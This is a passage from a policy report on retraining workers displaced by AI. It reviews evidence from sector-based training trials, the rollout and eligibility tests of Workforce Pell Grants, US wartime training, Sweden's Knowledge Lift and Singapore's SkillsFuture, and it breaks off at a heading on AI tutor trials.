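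The WIA trial does not refute the larger estimates either. If the nine extra trainees in every hundred people had each gained $1,466 a quarter, the average difference would have been about $132, roughly half the gain from one-on-one help that appeared in government records. The trial can rule out very large benefits but not benefits of this size. For now, the estimates by Hyman and colleagues are the best evidence on workers from AI-exposed jobs, though they are probably somewhat too high because training was not randomly assigned.

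A new trial could resolve this. Local offices that can't fund everyone could fill their last places by lottery. To avoid the weakness of the WIA trial, the lottery should include only people who have already chosen a course and can't otherwise pay for it. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in training rates between the two groups, so increasing that difference from 9 points to 45 would cut the number needed by 96 percent. Researchers would also have to record every participant's occupation before and after, include enough people from AI-exposed jobs, and follow them for at least four years, since some of TAA's gains took longer than that to appear.

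If lottery winners earned substantially more than losers whether hiring was weak or strong, the case for expanding training would be much stronger. If both groups recovered at the same rate, the money would be better spent on counselors or wage insurance. A trial that started in 2027 would produce results in about 2032.

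## Sector-based programs and Workforce Pell Grants

A few small nonprofit programs have the best record of any adult training in the United States. Each of these sector-based programs trains people for jobs in one industry and designs its courses with employers there. In randomized trials, they raised participants' earnings by 12 to 34 percent several years later, but one of the most successful has trained only about 240 people a year.

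Workforce Pell Grants could reach far more people because they pay for low-income students to take courses lasting 8 to 14 weeks. Congress created them in July 2025, and the first courses won approval almost 14 months later. The rules that keep out useless courses also slow the response to new demand, since a new course must run for a year before its students can get grants.

### How sector-based programs work

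Community organizations began developing sector-based programs in the late 1980s, as Katz, Roth and colleagues explain in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2021). A program picks an industry that is hiring for well-paid jobs, often health care, information technology or manufacturing, and finds out what its employers want new workers to know. Staff screen applicants, teach them job skills and general work habits, help them finish the course, introduce them to employers and often stay in touch after they start work.

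Many courses take six months or less. The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, built two- to eight-week courses to meet specific employers' requests.

Sector-based programs screen applicants more strictly than public job centers do. WorkAdvance, a trial of one model at four organizations, required a drug test. Depending on the organization, applicants also needed sixth- to tenth-grade reading and math skills or a high school diploma. They had to attend interviews and information sessions, which probably put off the less motivated. Each trial held its lottery after screening, so screening can't explain why the people offered a place did better than those who lost. But the results may not apply to people who would have failed the screening.

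### The trial results

Katz and colleagues reviewed four trials with about 6,500 participants in total, most of them low-income Black or Hispanic adults without college degrees. The table's gains are averages for everyone offered a place, including people who never finished. The table also includes later results for Project QUEST, which trains health care workers in San Antonio, and Year Up, which prepares people aged 18 to 24 for office and technology jobs.

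| Trial | People | Length of program | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three programs) | 1,014 | from 2 weeks to about 20 | 29% | – |
| WorkAdvance (four programs) | 2,564 | from 2 weeks to 32 | 14% | 12% after about six years |
| Project QUEST | 410 | 23 months on average | – | 15% in year 11 |
| Year Up | over 2,500 | 6 months of classes, 6 of internship | 39% | 30% in year 7 |

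These gains lasted unusually long. The gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance had disappeared by the tenth year, and the earlier federal trial of job training found no significant gains by the fifth. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* reports that QUEST participants earned $5,726 more than the comparison group in the ninth year and $4,616 more in the eleventh. The eleventh-year estimate is less certain because it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. *Fourteen Year Gains*, published in 2024 by the trial's researchers, is a 14-year follow-up.

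Year Up's earnings gain reached $8,251 in the seventh year, according to Abt Global's *Evaluating Year Up's Programs for Young Adults*. In *Benefits That Last*, Fein and Dastrup (2022) calculated a net return to society of $2.46 for each dollar spent, up from $1.66 after five years. The estimate rose because the costs came in the first year while the gains kept accumulating.

Per Scholas, a New York program that trains computer technicians, took part in two of the trials. People who applied around 2004 had earnings gains of 35 percent in the second year, and people who applied around 2012, when the course covered more of the technology industry, had gains of 26 percent. Few training programs have done well in two trials, especially trials eight years apart.

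These trials were also a stronger test of training than the large federal trial of the Workforce Investment Act, in which the offer of training raised the share of people who took a course by only 9 percentage points. At the four WorkAdvance organizations, the offer raised the share who got any education or training by 21 to 27 points. At Per Scholas, it raised the share with a credential in the target industry from 8 to 54 percent.

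All four trials enrolled people years before ChatGPT was released, though, and two of the strongest programs trained people for work that AI may now be changing. Year Up places people in their early twenties in entry-level technology and finance jobs, and employers have been hiring fewer people of that age for AI-exposed work since 2022. Health care programs like QUEST seem safer. A program can change its target industry, but it has to build new courses and find new employers to do so.

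### Why they work

Most of the gains came from better jobs rather than more work. Two years after the WorkAdvance lottery, people offered a place were more than twice as likely as the comparison group to work in the target industries, and they had moved into higher-paying occupations and industries.

Katz and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that employers provide too little training in skills that workers can take to a competitor. A nonprofit doesn't lose out when a worker changes employers, and a certificate that many employers recognize lets the worker benefit from the skill at any of them. The other is that people without degrees or contacts struggle to get interviews in high-wage industries even when they could do the work, and an organization that employers trust can vouch for them.

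Two WorkAdvance organizations, in Tulsa and northeast Ohio, offer some evidence that the programs do more than pick good applicants and find them jobs. Both began by placing many people in jobs quickly and later moved toward training people first. Comparing the two periods suggests that the training mattered, but only tentatively, because the lottery did not decide who entered early or late and the job market was also changing.

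If the gains come from getting people into a limited number of good jobs, the gain per trainee could shrink as programs grow. A hospital with 20 openings for technicians will hire 20 people whether a program trains 20 or 200.

### Why they stay small

*Escalating Gains* (Roder and Elliott, 2017) reports that Project QUEST had supported over 6,000 people in nearly 25 years, or about 240 a year. The WorkAdvance study enrolled 2,564 people in two years. If half of them were offered a place, each of the program's four organizations took about 160 people a year.

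Manning and Aguirre counted 6.1 million workers as most at risk from AI. If a tenth of them lost their jobs in one year, retraining that tenth would take about 2,500 organizations the size of QUEST.

Cost is another limit. QUEST costs about $14,400 per participant in 2022 dollars, according to Social Programs That Work's *Project QUEST*, nearly six times as much as the average federal training voucher. Training those 610,000 people at QUEST's cost would take nearly $9 billion, almost 18 times what the government spends on vouchers in a year. The spending could still be worthwhile, since a gain of around $5,000 a year covers QUEST's cost in about three years. But someone has to pay for the training upfront, and the benefits go mostly to the workers.

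Screening limits growth too. Per Scholas and QUEST can choose people who are ready for their courses, but a national program for displaced workers would have to serve people who read poorly or don't want to change careers. Such a program could lower the entry requirements and expect smaller gains, or keep the requirements and turn many people away.

Copying a successful program is also harder than funding it. The three programs in the first trial were all well established, and each raised second-year earnings by at least 27 percent. In WorkAdvance, which asked four organizations to follow one model, the average gain was about half as large. St. Nick's Alliance in New York, which trained people for environmental cleanup, had ten years' experience with vocational training, but its participants gained little. The Tulsa and Ohio organizations essentially built new programs for the trial, and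 these raised earnings by at least 12 percent. So new programs can succeed, but nobody can yet predict which ones will. QUEST's own trial covered one city and one industry, and Social Programs That Work recommends repeating it elsewhere.

### Workforce Pell from law to first student

Pell Grants have helped low-income students pay for college for more than 50 years, but until 2026 a course had to last at least 15 weeks and 600 hours to qualify. Community colleges had wanted shorter courses included for about a decade. Senators Tim Kaine and Rob Portman proposed an earlier version of the change, the JOBS Act, and the Washington Student Achievement Council's *Anticipating Workforce Pell* cites a 2019 New York Times article on how such a bill might backfire. Jim Hermes of the American Association of Community Colleges said in ABC News' *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford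 short-term job training* (2026) that worries about the quality of short courses had delayed the change.

President Trump signed Workforce Pell Grants into law on July 4, 2025, as part of a large tax and spending act.

| Date | Event | Time since the law |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Negotiators meet to draft the rules | 5 months |
| May 19, 2026 | Education Department publishes the final rule | 10 months |
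| July 1, 2026 | Grants open; 12 states have said which fields qualify | 12 months |
| By August 31, 2026 | First federal approvals, in Iowa and Indiana | 14 months |
| October 2026 | Students at five Texas colleges can seek grants | 15 months |
| November 24, 2026 | About three dozen programs approved in eight states | 17 months |

States had very different starting points. By March 2026, 14 states had introduced bills on Workforce Pell, and Pennsylvania already had an online portal for colleges' documents, according to EdTrust (2026). NPR's *Federal money for workforce training begins, but few programs qualify* (2026) reported just before the program opened that Michigan listed 267 eligible occupations, while Florida named 31 certificate programs. Carrie Warick-Smith of the Association of Community College Trustees advised colleges to treat the first year as a pilot and guessed that funding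 would begin in January 2027.

Texas moved faster. Students there can now use the grants to train as power-line workers, phlebotomists, pharmacy technicians, welders and machinists, or in heating and air conditioning (Dey, 2026, *Texas students can use Workforce Pell for job training*). Michigan has been much slower. Colleges and other providers submitted 42 programs, and the state approved three, which still need federal approval (Kozlowski, 2026, *Three Michigan training programs pass first step for new federal grant*).

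A student who started a 14-week course in October 2026 would finish in early 2027, about 18 months after the law passed. That is quick for a new federal program, and it is possible only because the courses already existed. But in less than a year within that period, the share of American firms using AI rose by about two-fifths.

### The tests a course must pass

Courses must last at least 8 but less than 15 weeks and include 150 to 599 hours of instruction, at an accredited college or school. The state's governor has to find that a course suits high-skill, high-wage or in-demand work, that it meets employers' hiring needs and that students can count it toward a longer certificate or degree. The US education secretary then checks its length and results. The Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Workforce Pell Grant Provisions* (2026) sets out three tests of those results:

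1. Completion. At least 70 percent of students must finish within one and a half times the normal length of the course.
2. Employment. At least 70 percent of those who finish must have a job in the second quarter after leaving.
3. Earnings. Tuition and fees can't exceed the course's "value-added earnings", which are graduates' median pay, adjusted for local prices, minus 150 percent of the federal poverty line for a single person.

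If a course barely met the 70 percent standards for completion and job placement, about half of its students would finish and find work (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Even so, the 39 programs that Michigan turned down did not yet meet the standards.

Whether a program passes the earnings test depends heavily on its price. In 2024, 150 percent of the poverty line was $22,590. Graduates of existing certificate programs in medical assisting and similar fields earned a median of about $29,600, so a course could charge up to about $7,000 and still pass. The Department of Education's final rule, *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), estimates that 46 percent of existing undergraduate certificate programs could pass. The share is 84 percent at public colleges and 14 percent at for-profit ones. The department calls the estimate an upper bound because the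 data leave out courses under 300 hours. About half of the for-profit programs could pass if they cut their prices.

Despite their name, value-added earnings don't measure how much a course raises pay. Someone who earned $35,000 both before and after a course gained nothing, yet a course full of such people would have value-added earnings of $12,410. Courses that attract experienced workers could therefore pass the test easily without helping them, while a good course for people starting from very low pay could fail. The test works better as a limit on what colleges can charge.

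The Department will first calculate value-added earnings for the 2030–31 school year, so the completion and employment tests will be the main checks on results for about four years. Many graduates would have found some job without the course, so a 70 percent employment rate is weak evidence that the course helped.

### What free short courses achieved before

The federal government had already tried Pell Grants for short courses in two experiments. Between 2012 and 2017, 46 colleges and training schools identified nearly 3,000 eligible students, and a lottery decided who was offered a grant. One experiment offered grants for job training lasting up to a year to people who already had a bachelor's degree. The other covered courses shorter than 15 weeks, like those Workforce Pell now pays for.

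The Institute of Education Sciences' *Evaluation of the Pell Grant Experiments Under the Experimental Sites Initiative* found that experimental Pell Grants, which averaged $1,800, raised course enrollment and completion by about 20 percentage points in the first experiment and about 10 in the second. The grants did not increase employment or earnings in the medium to long term.

That discouraging result doesn't show that short courses are worthless. The Department of Education's rule cites other studies that link short certificates to gains of $1,200 to $2,000 a year. If the offer led ten more people in every hundred to finish and each gained $2,000, the average difference would be only $200 a year. This trial, like the Workforce Investment Act one, could easily miss a difference that small.

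The experiments give clearer evidence on how many grants pay for extra training. More than half of the students offered a grant took one, but the offer raised enrollment in the shortest courses by only about 10 points. New America's *Short-Term Pell Evaluation Report Leaves Policymakers and Observers Shrugging* discusses an earlier report that put the increase at 15 points. Even with the larger increase, at least 70 percent of grants probably went to people who would have enrolled anyway. Those grants lowered students' costs, which may be worthwhile, but did not increase the number of people retrained.

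The Department expects an average of 187,000 Workforce Pell recipients a year through 2035. If 20 to 30 percent of them would not otherwise have enrolled, the policy would add roughly 37,000 to 56,000 trainees a year, about as many as the federal Dislocated Worker program trains now. The 187,000 estimate may be too high. The National Governors Association's *Workforce Pell* (2026) puts the cost at about $1.5 billion through 2034. At the experiments' average grant of $1,800, that would pay for roughly 100,000 grants a year. If each of the three dozen programs approved by late November enrolled 100 recipients a year, the total would be only 3,600.

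The experiments also took a long time to produce their main results, on jobs and pay. Thomas, Gonzalez and colleagues published these in *The Effects of Expanding Pell Grant Eligibility for Short Occupational Training Programs* (2024), 12 years after the first experiment began. Congress expanded the grants eight months later.

### Quality against speed

A college must run a course for 12 months before applying to make it eligible for Workforce Pell Grants, so the first students must pay for it themselves or find an employer who will. Suppose a college notices that nearby data centers need technicians. If designing and approving a certificate takes a year, the time the University of Missouri–Kansas City allows, and the college then runs the course for a year and waits three months for state and federal review, no student gets a grant until more than two years after the college noticed the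 need.

The state's list of eligible occupations could add to the delay. A comparison of 11 states' policies in the newsletter *Workforce Pell* found that most plan to update their lists every two years. The grants therefore suit occupations whose needs have been stable for years. This has some benefit for workers displaced by AI, because phlebotomy, welding and line work are probably less exposed to it than office jobs, and in the federal training records people who trained for less exposed work gained the most.

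The limits on length also exclude useful courses. St. Paul College in Minnesota has a 112-hour nursing assistant course that is 38 hours too short, so it plans to merge the course with one on giving medication. Students who want only the nursing assistant job would then study for longer than they need to. Most sector-based programs in the trials would not have qualified without changes either, because community organizations ran them. An outside organization can teach no more than a quarter of a Workforce Pell course, or just under half if it sponsors a registered apprenticeship. Per Scholas's 15-week course would also have been a week too long, and many of the Milwaukee courses would have been too short.

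The case for caution is still strong. Robert Kelchen, who studies higher education at the University of Tennessee, called the slow start "more a feature than a bug" because it gives officials time to check that courses are worth paying for. Chris Madaio of the Institute for College Access and Success told Kozlowski that admitting programs too freely would let in low-quality ones. A bad course wastes public money, takes time and wages from students, and uses up some of the limited number of semesters for which each student can get Pell Grants.

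Some of the delay comes from poor data and does nothing to improve quality. Many colleges and states don't track what happens to people who earn short certificates, and some rely on surveys of graduates. In *Do States Have the Data Capacity to Implement Workforce Pell?*, von Zastrow says states will need stopgaps, such as employment reports from training providers, until better systems are working. Linking course records to payroll records would let officials judge a course sooner and more accurately.

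The government could also reduce the conflict by giving grants to a small number of students in a new course while it builds a record, then expanding or ending the grants according to the results. This would risk a little money on some bad courses but let good ones receive grants up to a year sooner. Under current rules, a college whose course fails the completion or employment test must wait two years before trying the same or a similar course again, which may discourage colleges from trying unfamiliar ones.

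### RAISE US

RAISE US, a nonprofit that started in June 2026, is trying to move faster outside the federal system. Its founders are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and commerce secretary under President Biden, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana. It began with more than $500 million and is working first with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). It plans to test training programs and incentives, connect schools more closely with employers and explore tax changes that would encourage companies to keep people working.

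Constantin (2026), in *RAISE US*, describes RAISE US as a $1 billion nonprofit, and it won further corporate funding in October (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*). The $1 billion is substantial for a new nonprofit but small for the problem. It is about what the government spends on training vouchers in a single year, and at QUEST's cost per person it would train about 35,000 people once.

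RAISE US's partners may matter more than its budget. Sector-based programs grow slowly partly because each has to win over local employers, and RAISE US already has UPS, General Motors, Eli Lilly and IBM involved. If those companies committed to interviewing graduates in several states, a good program could expand without building every relationship from scratch. Its backers also include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which gives AI companies influence over how the country responds to job losses that their own products may cause. These companies also have an interest in showing that retraining works.

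RAISE US could be most useful for testing which sector-based programs still work when copied. It could fund the same program in all four states, fill the places by lottery and publish the results even if they are disappointing. Six-month courses could produce second-year earnings results by about 2029, a year before the first Workforce Pell course faces its earnings test.

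## Wartime training in the United States and Sweden's Knowledge Lift

Governments that made adult training a national priority have put about 2 to 5 percent of the workforce a year through substantial courses. The United States did this for war production from 1940, and Sweden for adults without a full secondary education from 1997. Singapore does it now through its permanent SkillsFuture system. American federal job training reaches about 0.1 percent of the labor force a year. But large training programs have not reliably raised trainees' pay. American war workers went into jobs that employers urgently needed to fill, while evaluations in Sweden and Singapore found that many courses had little or no effect on earnings.

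### Courses for war production

In June 1940, as France fell to Germany, Congress gave the US Office of Education $15 million to run short summer courses in public vocational schools. Congress added $60.5 million in October and more than $100 million the following July, according to the Bureau of Employment Security's August 1941 article *Vocational Training for Defense*. Shipyards and arms makers had hired few people for years, so machinists, ship fitters and tool designers were scarce almost immediately. In May 1941, 10,000 defense employers told state employment offices that they needed at least 478,000 more workers.

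The schools offered unemployed people classes that usually lasted 8 to 12 weeks. At first these refreshed the skills of tradesmen who had been out of work during the Depression. When the schools began to run out of such tradesmen, they taught beginners. Public employment offices supplied the trainees and, where possible, drew half of them from the Work Projects Administration, a federal program that gave unemployed people public jobs and kept paying its workers while they trained. When an employer or a union asked, the schools also started courses to prepare people already in defense jobs for promotion.

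Time magazine reported near the end of 1941 that the program had trained 1,776,000 people in 17 months, 29 times as many as in the First World War. Half of the country's 1,200 vocational schools were open 24 hours a day, and the defense effort needed to train at least three million more workers within a year.

The schools fell well short of the official plan to train two million people a year. *1942 education* (2013) puts the total since 1940 at 3,050,000, and a February 1943 editorial reprinted in Techniques' *Answering the Call to Duty* (2002) also gives just over three million. If the counts cover the same courses, the schools added only about 1.3 million people in a little over a year. Over the whole two and a half years, they trained about 1.2 million a year, or 2.2 percent of a labor force of about 56 million. Some people probably took more than one course, so the number of individuals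 was lower.

The training was cheap. Congress had appropriated $183.6 million for it by late 1941, or about $103 per trainee. That is roughly $2,300 in today's money, close to the $2,500 average for a federal training voucher now.

Women joined in large numbers only after the United States entered the war. The program had trained 11,552 women by December 1941 and 741,322 by April 1943. In the second half of 1942, 81 percent of the trained women who had jobs were working in war industries. That figure excludes women who found no job, but it is still far higher than the 37 percent of employed Trade Adjustment Assistance trainees who worked in the occupation they had studied.

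### Splitting skilled jobs into simple ones

Ten weeks was far too short to train a machinist, who normally served a long apprenticeship. The Bureau of Employment Security admitted that many trainees who had learned to read blueprints, use a micrometer and do shop arithmetic could at first do only the most elementary jobs in a plant. They were still worth much more to an employer than untrained people because they learned the work considerably faster. Welders, riveters and sheet-metal workers could more often do simple jobs straight away.

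Employers made short courses useful by splitting skilled jobs into simpler ones. For example, a machinist might spend ten hours of a 50-hour week setting up a machine, which takes years to learn, and 40 hours running it, which takes weeks to learn. If novices run the machines, one machinist can spend the whole week setting up five of them, so the plant needs one machinist instead of five. The Office of Defense Transportation's *Federal Aids to Training* (1942) describes the same approach, in which a short course prepared a beginner for a job needing a single skill and later courses added more.

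The government also set up the Training Within Industry (TWI) service, staffed largely by experienced supervisors and personnel managers on loan from companies. One of its first problems was a shortage of 350 lens grinders. TWI cut their training from 60 months to less than four, according to AllAboutLean's *More on TWI Programs*, which summarizes the service's final report.

TWI soon concentrated on supervisors, because each one could train many others. Its standard course taught groups of ten in five two-hour sessions. A trainer who taught ten supervisors, each of whom then taught ten new workers, reached 100 workers with ten hours of class time. The Training Within Industry Service's *Training Within Industry Program* lists three such courses. Job Instruction covered how to teach a task by preparing the learner, demonstrating each step, letting the learner try it, and then checking back.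 Job Methods covered simplifying the work, and Job Relations covered teamwork. TWI could enter a plant only with management's cooperation, and companies paid for their own training. By June 1941 it had influenced training at 892 companies with 1.5 million workers, and by 1945 it had certified more than 1.6 million people.

### What the research on TWI found

Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, collected data on all 11,575 companies that applied for TWI training. Trained firms performed better for years and kept the management practices they had learned, and their suppliers and customers improved too. Studying only applicants makes the comparison fairer, because firms that never applied probably differed from those that did. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions: A Comment on Bianchi and Giorcelli* reproduced the main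 findings and estimates the gain in sales at 5.3 percent in the first year, 21.7 percent after eight years and 16 percent after ten.

Those gains lasted longer than most returns to retraining workers, possibly because a company can pass on a better way of organizing work after the people who learned it have left. But the gains were in sales, so they don't show that the workers earned more, and they may not apply to companies that adopt AI to employ fewer people.

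There is no good estimate of how the training affected individual war workers' pay. Nearly everyone's chances of finding work improved during the war, so comparing trainees' earnings before and after would attribute the war's effects to the courses. Many jobs also disappeared in 1945, when the program closed. Goldin later found that more than half of the women who entered the labor force during the war had left it by 1950. Vocational educators expected that as many as 30 million veterans and war workers might need training for peacetime jobs.

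### Why it was possible to move so fast

Wartime employers had jobs waiting, which removed the biggest risk for trainees. They also took almost anyone, because they had no alternative. *The BNY in the Inter-War Era Labor History*, about the Brooklyn Navy Yard, notes that government yards could spend most of a year testing applicants in peacetime. During the war, much of the yards' work was done by people whom nobody would have considered capable of it a few years earlier. Today's sector-based programs, by contrast, get good results partly by screening applicants strictly.

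Paid training mattered because someone with no savings can't study for ten weeks without an income. Factory wages mattered to teenagers in the high school movement for the same reason. In 1940 about eight million Americans were unemployed, so most trainees gave up little pay to attend.

The instructors also knew how to weld and rivet already, the schools had some of the equipment, and the skills would stay useful until the war ended. Colleges preparing people for AI-related work have to guess which tasks employers will still pay people to do when a course finishes.

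Even so, training stopped being the main limit after about three years. By the fall of 1943 almost everyone willing to take a job had one, and door-to-door recruiters found few new workers. Manufacturers had lengthened the average work week by about eight hours and could not usefully lengthen it further. A country with mass layoffs from AI would have the opposite problem, with plenty of people to train and too few employers to hire them.

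### Sweden's Knowledge Lift

Sweden ran a similarly large program in peacetime. Unemployment had risen sharply in the early 1990s, and many adults had only the nine years of compulsory school or an older two-year secondary course. The Knowledge Lift, which ran from July 1997 to the end of 2002, aimed to give them the equivalent of a three-year upper secondary education.

Under the Knowledge Lift, Sweden's national government paid for about 100,000 full-time places a year, in a labor force of about 4.3 million, and municipalities ran the courses. More than a tenth of the labor force took part between 1997 and 2000. Students took mostly general subjects such as Swedish, English and mathematics, but could also choose vocational ones. Tuition was free, and unemployed people aged 25 to 55 could receive a grant equal to their unemployment benefit for up to a year, so enrolling cost them little.

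Over five and a half years, the program paid for about 550,000 full-time years of study. That was enough to give 13 percent of the labor force an extra year of schooling, a large increase in so short a time, though many participants studied part-time or for less than a year.

The effects on employment and pay were much weaker. In *The knowledge lift* (2004), Albrecht, van den Berg and Vroman used records for the whole Swedish population to compare changes in each person's employment and income. They found that the program helped young men find work but had no significant effect on average income. In 2003, Erika Ekström had reported worse results for Swedish adult education, with men's earnings falling 3 to 6 percent and no significant effect on women's.

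Anders Stenberg and Olle Westerlund reached a more favorable conclusion in a 2008 study of only long-term unemployed people. Those who studied for more than one semester earned substantially more afterward, and the benefits to society exceeded the costs within five to seven years. The result is probably a poor guide to what happens when someone with a steady job goes back to school, because long-term unemployed people give up less pay to study and may find a new qualification more useful given the stigma of being out of work.

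Stenberg and Westerlund also compared the general courses with Sweden's vocational training for the unemployed, using earnings records up to 2010. People who took vocational training earned more at first, but the two groups' earnings converged, and women with little earlier schooling eventually did better with general courses. The comparison suggests that two or three years is too soon to judge general education, as it was for Trade Adjustment Assistance, but it doesn't show how either group would have done without training.

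A program this large can also affect people who never enroll. In *The aggregate labor market effects of the Swedish knowledge lift program*, Albrecht, van den Berg and Vroman (2008) fitted a model in which workers with different skills search for jobs to data collected before the program, then used it to forecast the program's effects. In such a model, more educated workers can lead employers to create better jobs, so wages may rise by more than a study of participants alone would show. The model predicted positive effects overall, including higher wages. This forecast is weaker evidence than a measured gain, and Sweden's strong economic recovery in those years would have raised employment anyway.

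### Singapore's standing system

Singapore has tried to avoid building a new program for each shock. SkillsFuture, which began in 2015, subsidizes courses at more than 700 training providers and gave every citizen aged 25 or over an initial credit of S$500 to spend on them. Manpower minister Tan See Leng said in his *Speech at Second Reading of Skills and Workforce Development Agency (SWDA) Bill* (2026) that the number of people in supported training rose from 418,000 in 2016 to more than 600,000 in 2025, about a fifth of the resident workforce.

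That figure overstates how many people are learning a new occupation. SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026) reports that many people rushed to use a one-off extra credit before it expired in December 2025. The most popular subjects among credit users were information technology, food and drink, and security work, and some people spent the money on online subscriptions. Only 123,000 people took courses with a direct effect on employability, such as full qualifications and career transition programs. That is 4 to 5 percent of the resident workforce, still higher than the American wartime rate.

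Since May 2024, people aged 40 and over have had another S$4,000 to spend on a narrower list of courses. More than 36,000 people used it in the first year, and the number taking career transition programs rose from about 1,500 to 8,500, according to the Singapore Ministry of Education's *Career Impact of SkillsFuture Credits, Mid-Career Training Allowance and Level-Up Programme* (2025). Claims averaged only about S$670 a person, partly because subsidies already covered up to 90 percent of fees.

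Replacing the income students lose while they study is harder than subsidizing their tuition. In 2025 Singapore's government began paying mid-career students half of their previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to 24 months of full-time study. Only 5,300 people received the allowance that year, about 0.2 percent of the workforce. In March 2026 the government added an allowance of S$300 a month for part-time students, which it expects to help 10,000 people a year. Someone with a mortgage and children may sensibly refuse to live on half pay for a year, even when the course is nearly free.

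Singapore has also reorganized its training system with AI in mind, merging the agency that ran training with the one that helped people find jobs. In March 2026 it began offering small firms free AI classes and advice, but it expects to reach only about 2,000 employers in three years (Puthucheary, 2026, *MOE Committee of Supply Debate 2026 Response*).

On September 16 the merged agency launched a list of more than 200 AI courses from about 30 providers. Citizens who take one get six months' free use of a paid AI product such as ChatGPT Plus, as Sue-Ann Tan (2026) reports in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*. The offer began about seven months after the prime minister announced the free tools in his February budget, half the time Workforce Pell took to approve its first course. Singapore moved quickly because the providers, subsidies and enrollment system already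 existed. It is too early to know whether the courses help anyone keep or find a job.

### Whether SkillsFuture raises pay

Studies of training in Singapore suggest small gains from short courses and larger gains from long ones. *Drivers of Skills Accumulation in Singapore* (Chia, Ang and Lee, 2025) used a survey that interviewed 2,004 people in both 2017 and 2021. It compared changes in pay between people who had trained and people who had not, so that fixed traits such as ability could not distort the result. The estimated wage gain for full-time employees was 0.3 percent, or S$15 a month for someone earning S$5,000, and was not statistically significant.

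Trainees felt more secure and satisfied in their jobs, especially those without a diploma. But these workers are the least likely to train. In 2021, 85 percent of people with degrees had taken some training, compared with 24 percent of those who had not completed secondary school. A system that lets people choose whether to train may therefore widen the gap between these groups, even if it is open to everyone.

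Matched comparisons show larger earnings gains from longer courses. *Returns To Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training* (2019) found that people who completed a short module earned 0.8 percent more the next year than similar people who had not, while those who completed a full qualification earned 5.8 percent more. Unemployed trainees were about three percentage points more likely to have a job. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2024) estimated gains of 4.6 to 10.8 percent from longer courses for people who already had a diploma. The true effects may be smaller, because people who choose long courses might have earned more anyway.

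Singapore also runs programs in which employers hire people first and then train them, the closest modern equivalent to the wartime arrangement. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry found that participants' wages were 2.5 percent higher in the first year and 5.8 to 6.5 percent higher in the next four, with larger benefits for older workers and those outside professional jobs. About nine in ten were still employed two years after the program, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026). In the career transition programs, where people train first and then look for work, only about half found a new job within six months.

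Part of that difference arises because employers hire people they expect to do well. Hiring people before training them also limits enrollment to the number of openings employers will fill with beginners. That number was very large in 1941 but could be very small in a weak job market.

### The share of the workforce trained each year

To put the programs on the same scale, the table uses a labor force of 56 million for the United States and 4.3 million for Sweden, and a resident workforce of 2.5 to 3 million for Singapore.

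| Program | People a year | Share of workforce | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US war production courses, 1940–42 | 1.2 million | 2.2% | 8–12 weeks |
| Training Within Industry, 1940–45 | over 300,000 | 0.6% | 10 hours |
| Knowledge Lift, 1997–2002 | 100,000 full-time places | 2.3% | up to a year or more |
| SkillsFuture, all courses, 2025 | 606,000 | about 20% | from hours to years |
| SkillsFuture, courses aimed at employability, 2025 | 123,000 | 4–5% | varies widely |
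| SkillsFuture, full-time with allowance, 2025 | 5,300 | 0.2% | months to 2 years |

The share trained each year falls sharply as courses get longer, so the 20 percent for SkillsFuture is weak evidence of how fast a country could move people into new occupations. The wartime United States and Sweden trained similar shares each year, but the amount of study differed greatly. If every American trainee had studied full-time for ten weeks, and a full year of study is 40 weeks, the war production courses would have provided about 300,000 years of study annually, or 0.5 percent of the labor force. The Knowledge Lift provided about four times as much relative to the size of Sweden's labor force.

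When careers last 40 years, young people entering work replace about 2.5 percent of the workforce each year. A national drive to give adults a year of schooling could therefore, at best, roughly double the speed at which new skills spread, if schools also taught those skills to every young person.

Training 2.2 percent of today's American labor force each year would reach about 3.8 million people, 19 times the number who now get federal training vouchers. At the wartime cost per person, this would take less than $9 billion a year. But that money paid for ten weeks of instruction in existing schools, and employers supplied the jobs and most of the remaining training. A year at a community college with income support, which is closer to what Sweden offered, would cost several times as much per person, and graduates would still have to find their own jobs.

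## Using AI to teach faster

If people learn new skills faster with AI, schools and training programs have a better chance of keeping up with changes in skill demand. The evidence that AI speeds up learning is mixed so far. In randomized trials reported in 2026, the effects of AI tutors ranged from large gains on exams to a large fall in grades, and many students barely used the tutors. At work, AI assistants have helped new employees perform well sooner, but people who let AI do a task for them tend to learn less from it. AI can also cut the time it takes to write a course, but it does much less to reduce the time spent on approvals and hiring, or the months that trainees go without pay.

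### Measuring gains in learning

Researchers usually report learning gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. This lets them compare trials that used different tests. If a test has an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 15, about two-thirds of students score between 45 and 75. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations is about 4 points, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites a median gain of 0.10 standard deviations in randomized trials in schools. One-to-one tutoring by people raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026).

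Standard deviations don't directly measure how fast students learn. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations can equal more than a year of ordinary progress in a poorer country, where students typically learn less each year, but it would equal less in a country with stronger schools. The tutor trials below measured how much students knew after a fixed period. None measured how much sooner students reached a fixed standard, and reaching it sooner is what would shorten a training program.

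### Trials of AI tutors

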